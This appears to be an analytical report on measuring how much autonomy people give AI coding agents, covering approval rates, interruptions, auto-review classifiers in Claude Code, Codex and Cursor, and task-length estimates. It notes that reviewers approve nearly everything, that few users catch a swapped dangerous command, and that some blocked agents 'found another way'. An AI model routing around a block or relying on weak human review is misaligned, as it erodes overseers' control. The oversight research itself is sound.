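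Their interviews help explain the limits. In 16 of 20 case studies, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and teams said they restricted autonomy to keep their systems reliable. Speed was rarely the obstacle, as 66% of surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same ten-step figure as a sign of real limits in what the models can do. In its simulated online shop, the best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks. The two explanations are compatible, because a team has good reason to limit how many steps an unreliable agent takes, but they lead to different forecasts. If unreliability is the main reason for the step limits, teams should relax them as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human checks may last as a deliberate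 design choice, in which case step counts could stay low long after the checks are no longer necessary.

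## Approvals, interruptions and questions

The teams that build production agents often decide in advance when a person steps in. With a coding agent, the user decides much of this by approving actions, changing settings and sometimes stopping the agent. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. Records of these events are more direct evidence of oversight than run time is, but they depend heavily on the product's settings. A change to Claude Code's defaults in August 2026 disrupted nearly all of these records.

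### Four different approval rates

"Approval rate" can mean at least four things. The table applies each to the web-shop session, in which the agent made seven tool calls and the developer answered two permission prompts. The published figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study and August 2026 announcement.

| Measure | Web-shop session | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of permission prompts that users approve | 2 of 2 | 97% in Claude Code (August) |
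| Share of sessions on full auto-approve | Doesn't count as one, because the developer still got prompts | About 20% for new Claude Code users, over 40% for experienced ones (February) |
| Share of actions with any human involvement | Probably 7 of 7, because the developer was directing the work | 73% of API tool calls (February) |
| Share of plans that users accept | The agent presented no plan | 61% in Claude Code (August) |

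If the developer had set the session to full auto-approve, it would have counted towards the second measure but not the first, because there would have been no prompts to approve.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9%.

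These results can be compatible, although they seem to conflict if an interruption is a sign of distrust. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Users on auto-approve don't have that checkpoint and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

A rough calculation shows how much this explanation would have to account for. Suppose the interrupt rate depends only on the permission setting, with a rate of a under manual approval and b under auto-approve, and that turns divide between the settings as sessions do. Then

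0.8a + 0.2b = 5% and 0.6a + 0.4b = 9%,

which gives a = 1% and b = 21%. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often on auto-approve. That is possible, but it's a big gap, so other causes probably contribute. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in, and longer turns leave more time for an interruption. An account's later sessions also take place at later dates, so the comparison mixes experience with new models and features.

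Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people getting round to changing that setting.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a faster model could reduce those without making better decisions. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. A low interruption rate could mean that the agent made few mistakes or that nobody was watching.

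Intervention counts are easier to interpret alongside a measure of success. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This makes it less likely that people had just stopped paying attention. But the average seems to cover sessions of all difficulties, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged both difficulty and success. A doubling from 10% to 20% would also have very different implications for a forecast than a doubling from 40% to 80%.

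The fall in interventions is compatible with the rise in interruptions. The intervention figures are per session and track one company's staff over time, while the interruption figures are per turn and compare users by experience. "Intervention" also probably covers more than pressing stop. At 9 interruptions per hundred turns, a session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions.

Other companies count interventions in different units. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a company case study, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of 2. The average is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 3.3, because the case study counts interventions per piece of requested work rather than per session, and includes any steering, correction or guidance.

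### When the agent stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Questions and interruptions both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped:

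| Reason | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Agents' questions about which approach to take will probably change at a different speed from their requests for access. A more capable model might choose between approaches by itself, but it can't supply a password that nobody has given it. Requests for access depend more on how companies set up accounts for agents.

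Counting questions also doesn't separate useful ones from needless ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tries to make this distinction when scoring an agent's autonomy. Its scoring instructions lower the score only for unnecessary steering by the user, not for questions about essential information that the agent couldn't have known.

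Product updates changed how often Claude Code asks questions and what happens when users don't answer. According to *Compare Versions*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, a version from May 2026 had Claude reserve its multiple-choice questions for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself". Another copy of the notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, lists a July change that made the agent wait for an answer by default instead of continuing without one. This change should lengthen the waits that questions cause. The May update should reduce the number of questions, so a fall in questions over that summer would be weak evidence that the agent had become better at working alone.

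### Human involvement in API calls

Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other firms build on its API, judging each call from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

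The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't measure how many jobs include an irreversible step. If an agent made 124 harmless calls and then emailed a customer in every job, its share would also be 0.8%, even though every job included an irreversible step.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. However, Claude rated both complexity and human involvement, and the two ratings may not be fully independent. One of Anthropic's examples of a complex task is "autonomously finding zero-day exploits" (attacks that use previously unknown security flaws), which already implies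 a lack of human involvement.

These involvement figures are upper bounds, because many transcripts contain human-written text even though no person is directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people all day, and a classifier can mistake the people who wrote them for supervisors. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%. The figures don't count any review inside customers' own software, so actual oversight could still be higher.

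Some agents have no approval step to measure. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users no way to get involved during a task. Six of the 30 products they documented could run without a person once an event such as a new email started them. An industry-wide approval rate would leave out agents like these, which are among the most autonomous.

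### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic reported 97%. The rate can rise by at most three more points, however much autonomy people give their agents.

Information theory offers a way to measure the problem. If users approve a share p of prompts, the average information in one decision, in bits, is

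H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a user's approval decision is 1 bit when users approve half of the prompts and 0 when they approve all of them. At a 97% approval rate, it is about 0.19 bits. For plans, which users accept 61% of the time, it is about 0.96 bits, or about five times as much.

A high approval rate also does little to distinguish careful users from careless ones. Suppose a user wouldn't want 30 of every 1,000 commands an agent proposes. Someone who reads every command and rejects those 30 approves 97%, while someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex examines every request that reaches it and still approves about 99%.

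Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through approval prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the percentage alone isn't enough to establish it. Anthropic tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work in an environment built for the study. Only 13.6% of them rejected a clearly dangerous command swapped into one of their approval prompts.

Approval is therefore poor evidence of scrutiny. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. The paper also recommends looking at how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Approval times are probably the easiest of these to get from logs. A user who approves a long script within a second can't have read much of it, although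 a slow approval may only mean that the user was away.

The approval rate can fall even as trust grows. For example, a user might get 100 prompts and reject three, then exempt 80 routine commands from prompts and treat the rest as before. The user now approves 17 of the 20 remaining prompts, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 85% while the agent gains autonomy.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had created a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

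Anthropic also reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. This August figure isn't comparable with February's 20% to over 40%, so the difference doesn't show that bypassing stagnated or declined. The August figure covers sessions from all users and counts only the mode at the start, while February's figures describe users at different levels of experience. Some people who would have bypassed prompts in February could also have been using the new automatic review by August.

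Users seem to give plans more attention, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. But the option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code is labelled "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably requests for changes. If users rejected 39% of revised plans too, 94% of jobs would have an approved plan within three attempts. A single approval can also cover a lot of work, because one of the options starts the job with automatic review switched on. If users approve more plans and fewer single commands, the number of approvals will fall, even though people may be thinking more about what the agent does.

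### A new default from August 2026

In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, file reads and edits within the project go ahead without review, and a classifier checks most shell commands and other riskier actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the early rollout dates. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reports that the new default took effect on 14 August. According to its documentation, Anthropic later extended the default to every plan from version 2.1.283. That version must have come out after 19 September, the date *Claude Code Auto Mode* gives for version 2.1.278.

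| Date in 2026 | Availability of auto mode |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| After 19 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

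If the developer repaired the web shop in auto mode, the classifier would check the test runs, and the file read and edits would proceed without a check. Unless the classifier repeatedly blocked something, there would be no prompts, and the approval rate would be undefined, with zero approvals out of zero prompts.

Across all users, the few prompts that remain come mostly from repeated blocks or from rules that people wrote to force a question. A new approval rate would describe these unusual cases, so it can't continue the 97% series. The share of sessions on auto-approve should jump if auto mode counts, but it will probably fall if only sessions that bypass all checks count, because auto mode offers much of the same convenience.

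Auto mode could make interruptions more or less frequent. Users can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so they have more reason to interrupt, but they also have less reason to stay at the screen. The agent's questions should become rarer, because auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. A forecaster has to model the switch to auto mode explicitly instead of fitting one trend line to the data from before and after it.

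The break is also gradual and incomplete. Users who had already chosen another default may have kept it, and people on older versions didn't get the change until they updated. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs unless someone sets another mode. In the settings files, the value for Manual mode is still "default", so an analyst could easily misread it as the mode that most people now get.

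There are also many smaller breaks. Anthropic's changelog (2026) shows that on 3 November Claude Code began asking before a web or shell command sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check and removed the prompt. Anyone comparing weekly prompt counts for that month would need to know about both changes.

Before August, users had to deliberately bypass prompts, so that choice was some evidence of their trust. Under the new default, returning to Manual takes effort, which makes that choice more informative. The share of users who switch back would be worth tracking, provided that the company separates them from people whose employer chose the setting.

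### Similar changes in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs approval to go beyond it. With Auto-review, a second agent makes that decision. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
| --- | --- |
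| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review and got approval | 713 |
| Blocked, after which the agent found another way | 4 |
| Blocked, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted a person. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduces such interruptions roughly 200-fold overall. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox limits stay the same. The agent does, however, work with far less human oversight.

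This change should appear in usage data more gradually than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes Auto-review as a feature that applies "when turned on", so its spread depends on people choosing it. By late April, it already accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app. It may not have been used in most sessions, because long sessions use more tokens.

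A setting can also disappear from the data. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes how OpenAI deprecated and then removed "--full-auto", an option that many scripts used to run Codex without approval prompts. Recorded use of that option would fall to zero even if every script kept running unattended under another setting.

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, has a mode called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that the agent interrupts the person at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. The similar figure for Claude Code, 5% to 9%, counts people interrupting the agent.

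Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users, while existing users have to switch it on. This difference alone could lead new users to approve fewer actions by hand than experienced users, the opposite of what Anthropic found in Claude Code.

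## Task length and success estimated from transcripts

The agent repaired the web shop in four minutes, but an experienced developer might have needed an hour, mostly to find out why the test failed. The human time is a better measure of how much work the developer handed over, because it doesn't depend on how fast the model or the tests run, or on whether approval prompts are switched on. It is also closer to the units of METR's time horizon. But nobody repaired the shop by hand, so a language model has to estimate the human time from the transcript.

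### What the model estimates

For the Codex study, Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini estimate how many minutes of active work an experienced human would need to complete the user's request without AI. They instructed the model to leave out waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's run time, and to answer zero if the user made no real request.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies a similar method to 100,000 ordinary chats. Claude had to reason for a few sentences, then estimate how many hours the task would take a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools. The estimates averaged about 1.4 hours.

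METR gave its model stricter instructions when studying its own staff's Claude Code sessions. GPT-4o first summarised the agent's actions in each transcript but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated the time needed to produce only the successful output. The estimate excluded time spent on rejected or abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

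The wording of the instructions affects which work is counted. If the web-shop developer had thrown away the leap-year test, OpenAI's instructions would still count it because the developer asked for it, and Anthropic's would count it because Claude wrote it. METR's would count only the repair. A rise in OpenAI's estimates therefore shows that people are asking for bigger jobs, whether or not they get a usable result.

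### Testing the estimates

Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate task length on 1,000 tasks from open-source projects that had recorded how long each task took. The correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.46, against 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Both correlations use the logarithms of the times, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Rewording the question hardly changed Claude's estimates, but consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

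METR compared its model's estimates with 34 human estimates. Staff estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues. The log correlation was 0.83, and the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.91, even if the 34 sessions were a random sample.

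Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports a larger test. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, and 126 Devin users estimated how long the work in 258 sessions would have taken without it. On the 233 sessions that Cognition hadn't used to develop its method, the method's estimates had a log correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, and about half were within a factor of two of them.

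Johnston and colleagues used 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score.

| Test | What the model read | Comparison | Correlation | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Task title and description | Recorded working time | 0.46 | Short tasks too long, long tasks too short |
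| Johnston and colleagues | Contest problem | Five fastest solvers | 0.65 | Too long |
| METR | Shortened transcript | Human estimates | 0.83 | Mostly too long |
| Cognition | Full session record | Users' estimates | 0.74 | Too short by about half, before correction |

None of these tests compares estimates from real agent sessions with measured human times. Anthropic and OpenAI had measured times but no agent transcripts. METR and Cognition had agent transcripts, but only people's guesses about the time. The Codeforces test is a poor check on long requests because contest problems are self-contained and meant to be solved within a few hours. The five fastest solvers are also not typical, which probably explains part of the gap between their times and the estimates.

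The estimates are also too low in some series and too high in others, so a forecaster can't correct them all by the same factor. Cognition multiplied its raw estimates by about two, but doing the same to METR's would have made them worse. A trend can still be informative if the error stays constant, which requires the company to use the same model and instructions for every estimate.

Time estimates can be right on average on a logarithmic scale and still add up to too low a total. Cognition gives the example of a two-hour estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. The true time is then one hour or four, which averages 2.5 hours. In Cognition's data, the users' total was 1.4 times the model's, even after the correction.

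### Codex requests over eight hours

In December 2025, 35.4% of the Codex users in OpenAI's sample sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who sent at least one request that would have taken eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

The sample is 0.1% of personal accounts, all opted in, so its results don't cover business users. The data for February and March are also incomplete, which affects an "at least one" measure more than it would an average. Someone with a 25.6% chance of sending an eight-hour request in a full month has only about a 14% chance in half a month, so the shape of the curve in those two months means little.

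The measure also rises when people simply use Codex more. If a share q of requests exceeds eight hours and a user sends n requests a month, the chance of sending at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is that long. A user who sends 21 requests a month then has a 2.1% chance of sending at least one long request, and a user who sends 296 has a 25.6% chance. A fourteenfold increase in requests per user would reproduce the whole rise even if no one asked for harder work.

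Heavier use probably doesn't fully explain the rise in the eight-hour share. By the same formula, the one-hour share would rise from 35.4% to 70.2% with only 2.8 times as many requests. If use had grown by that much and the mix of requests had stayed the same, the eight-hour share would have reached about 6%. Very long requests therefore probably grew as a share of all requests, perhaps by a factor of five.

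That calculation assumes that everyone sends a similar number of requests. In practice, light users can keep the one-hour share low while heavy users send far more requests than before, so it is harder to rule out increased use as the only explanation. But that explanation would require requests per user to have grown by even more than fourteenfold.

Estimation errors add to the problem because a single inflated estimate can move a user into the eight-hour group. Suppose the Codex estimates are unbiased but about as noisy as Cognition's, with half of them within a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a two-hour request has about a 9% chance of getting an estimate of eight hours or more. The chance of getting at least one such estimate grows with the number of requests, reaching about 60% for a user who sends ten two-hour requests.

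OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing, for each month, the share of all requests above each threshold and the number of requests per user. It has published shares for May by a request's position in its thread, and the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. The same figures for December would show whether requests themselves had become longer.

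OpenAI could also score the same number of randomly chosen requests from each user, say 20 a month, so that heavier use can't raise the result. It could also follow the same people over time. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so most people in the May sample probably weren't using Codex in December. To deal with estimation errors, OpenAI would need human estimates for a sample of requests near the eight-hour threshold.

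When a whole distribution shifts upwards, the share above a high threshold grows much faster than the median. So even if every estimate is right, the twelvefold rise in the eight-hour share doesn't mean that people's largest requests became twelve times longer. If the lengths of users' largest monthly requests follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the published shares imply a still very fast fourfold rise in the median over five months, from just under 40 minutes to about two and a half hours.

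### A time horizon from real usage

Estimating how long a task can be before failure becomes likely requires data on both length and success, because a user can ask for eight hours of work and get nothing usable. *Economic primitives* (2026), an edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, combined the two using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long a human would need for the task in each record and judged whether the task had succeeded.

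Anthropic then grouped the records by type of task, using O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks involved in each occupation. Each task type became a point on a chart, with its human time on one axis and its success rate on the other. Anthropic fitted a straight line through the points, which has the form

s = a − bt,

where s is the success rate, t is the human time in hours, a is the success rate at zero hours and b is how much success falls with each extra hour. The usage-derived horizon is the time at which s reaches 50%.

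On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the trend line reached 50% only when Anthropic extended it to about 19 hours. METR's benchmark gave a time horizon of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out after the sample period.

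One likely reason for the 19 hours is that people on Claude.ai split work into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of ten one-hour steps, and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time. If it works alone and any mistake ruins the job, it succeeds 35% of the time. If a user checks each step and asks for one retry when it fails, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90%. The model is equally capable in both cases, and the improvement comes from the user's checks and retry requests, so the 19 hours don't show how long a job Claude could complete unattended.

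The API figure has almost the opposite problem, because each record contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. If an agent edits one file correctly, Claude may judge that record a success even though the job later fails. In *Learning curves* (2026), the next edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. More Claude Code traffic could therefore change the API horizon even if the model stayed the same.

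Both horizons are also sensitive to how generously Claude judges success. If the API success rate falls in a straight line from 60% to 50% at 3.5 hours, it drops about 2.9 percentage points per hour. If Claude overestimated the success rate by five percentage points at every task length, the true API horizon would be 1.75 hours, half the published figure.

On Claude.ai, the average conversation involved work that would take a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of conversations succeeded. A straight line from that point to 50% success at 19 hours falls by only about 1.1 percentage points per hour, so correcting for the same five-point overstatement would shorten the horizon by almost five hours. Anthropic checked its classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, and against internal and synthetic data for the API. It describes the results as directionally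 accurate, which may not be enough to rule out a five-point error.

The estimate also depends on how the records are weighted. The average API record involved 1.7 hours of human work and had a 49% success rate. A standard regression line that weighted every record equally would pass through those averages, so it would cross 50% at less than 1.7 hours. The published line is higher, presumably because rare types of task count as much as common ones. The line also compares different kinds of work, so its slope may not show how success changes as the same kind of job gets longer.

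People also choose which tasks to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that a better model might not raise the horizon. Users could respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks, which would leave success rates unchanged. The horizon could then stay flat even while capability and delegation both grew rapidly.

Neither the March nor the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index gives a new horizon in its main text, and Anthropic dates the last update of the Index to 26 June. The published figures therefore still describe usage from November 2025. They cover a single week, with only one data point for each product, so they cannot show a trend.

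The later editions show how changes in the user base could affect such a trend. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average human time for Claude.ai tasks fell by about two minutes as more casual users joined and coding work moved to the API. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about four points higher than newer users, after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and type of use. If success falls by 1.1 points for each additional hour of task length, a four-point difference shifts the horizon by nearly four hours. An influx of beginners could therefore shorten the measured horizon even while the models improve.

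In the June edition, Anthropic describes sessions as increasingly consisting of long-running agentic tasks, which makes an update more desirable. It would be better to base the update on whole Claude Code sessions than on isolated API records, because an analyst could then see whether the finished job succeeded and how often the user had to help.

### Time saved per minute of attention

METR calculated how much time agents saved from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided its estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

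METR estimated the time a person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. If the two web-shop jobs would have taken 80 minutes by hand, and both of the developer's messages fell within one window, the savings factor would be eight. This method might miss time spent reading the result without typing, which would make the factor too high.

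The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. This ratio is a closer measure of autonomy than task length alone because it captures how much work a person gets for each minute of active involvement. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. But seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the difference.

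METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on uplift, meaning the increase in a person's productivity from using AI. One reason is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped, and an agent doesn't save them the time that work would have taken by hand. Anthropic surveyed its own employees and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was of this kind. Among the eight METR code changes that one staff member assessed, such work made up about 47% of the estimated human time.

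The estimates of human time are probably too long as well. METR's model tended to count a session as a success if the user left without complaining, and it scored each session separately, so it could miss a second attempt at a job that had already failed. The staff are also specialists who may work faster than the generic experienced engineer described in the instructions. When several of them estimated their own time savings over a few days, every estimate was below METR's figure.

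Finally, people don't spend the whole day working with an agent. In METR's example, someone works four times as fast during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings. They finish 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, so their overall speedup is 2.5 times. A forecaster who applied the coding speedup to the whole day would overstate the overall speedup by 60%.

### Estimates from public code

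Outsiders can apply a similar method to public code without access to telemetry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed OpenAI's public repository for Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. It contains 7,524 merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the project accepted. Three models estimated how long each one would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they were active.

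| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In Epoch AI's headline comparison, the share of days with more than 24 hours of work, estimated as the time an engineer would need by hand, rose from 2% to 8%. The 2% represents just two days in a partial quarter, so the later quarters are a better guide. They show little change during 2025 and then a sharp rise in 2026.

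The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Their hour estimates differed more, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the typical pull request. If every estimate were double the true value, the 24-hour column would show days with at least 12 hours of work. The trend would still be upward, but its speed depends on the threshold. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of days above 24 hours grew about eightfold, while the share above 12 hours grew about three and a half times.

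Epoch AI also notes that METR's accuracy figures don't apply to its own estimates, because its models read code changes and their descriptions instead of full transcripts. Cognition's tests suggest that this difference matters, since its estimator did worse when it was given only the agent's edits than when it was given the full session, including the investigation behind a fix. The number of changed lines alone explained only 27% of the variation in the users' estimates on a logarithmic scale.

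The dates are also uncertain, because Epoch AI divides each pull request's hours evenly among the days on which someone saved changes to it. If an engineer worked on something for a week and saved it all on Friday, all the hours would be counted on Friday. With only 41 contributors, a few people who started running several agents at once could also account for much of the rise.

Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, for much the same reason as METR. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently. Readers also can't tell from the figures how much of the work the agents did unattended, because a merged pull request looks the same whether an engineer steered every edit or came back to a finished result.

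## Kinds of work and who makes the decisions

Transcripts often show who made the decisions, unlike merged code. Anthropic has used them to sort sessions by kind of work and to estimate how many decisions people left to the agent. This breakdown could give early warning of growing autonomy, because delegation can rise sharply in a small field long before the overall average changes noticeably. For example, if legal work makes up 1% of an agent's sessions and the share of it that lawyers delegate completely rises from 10% to 60%, the share across all sessions rises by only half a percentage point.

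### How the work in Claude Code changed

In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic gave each session one of nine labels for its main activity. The mix changed considerably in seven months:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

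Agents may have repaired just as much code despite the fall in the share of fixing sessions. An agent that used to build a feature in one session and repair it in the next might now test and repair the feature while building it. The repair session would then disappear from the count, even though the agent was doing more by itself. But the share would also fall if agents wrote fewer bugs or if new users mostly wanted documents.

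The average estimated value of a session's work also rose by 27%. Anthropic had a model estimate what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimates rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing code. All three rose by more than the average, so either other kinds of work gained less or the mix shifted towards cheaper work. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. They are also only indirect evidence of autonomy, because people may supervise expensive work more closely.

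### Who decides what to do and how to do it

Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

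In the web-shop session, the developer decided to repair the checkout test and later to add a leap-year test, while the agent decided how to make the repair. If the classifier listed only those three planning decisions, the developer's share would be 67%. The agent chose which file to read and what to edit, so the developer's share of execution decisions would be close to zero.

The planning share is probably more useful for forecasting. Claude already makes about 80% of execution decisions, so that figure can rise by at most 20 points, while its share of planning decisions could rise by 70. But Anthropic's main text gives only averages for the whole seven months, so outsiders can't see whether the planning share is already shifting. The shares also don't reflect how much each decision matters. A user who makes the single decision to replace the shop's payment system probably shapes the work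 more than an agent that makes ten decisions about how to do it.

Counting the agent's actions per prompt avoids having to judge who decided what. In the study, Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than 100. It took about eight per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated, on a five-point scale, how expert each user appeared to be at the task. An accountant who has never used Python, but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, counts as an expert. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

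Differences in the work explain much of that gap. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140%. Even the 41% may partly reflect how the classifier works. It infers expertise from signs such as how precisely users frame their directions, and a precise prompt may give the agent more to do.

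### Agents outside software development

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study. Its share of jobs could be much smaller if coding jobs take more tool calls than other jobs. Software's share wasn't falling in a separate Anthropic series based on API transcripts, where computer and mathematical tasks rose from 44% in August 2025 to 46% in November.

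According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

Such growth rates can mean few new users when a group starts small. Suppose there are 100 users, made up of 20 knowledge workers, whose number grows by 30% a month, and 80 developers, whose number grows by 10%. In the first month, developers gain eight people and knowledge workers gain six. But if both rates lasted six months, knowledge workers would make up about 40% of users.

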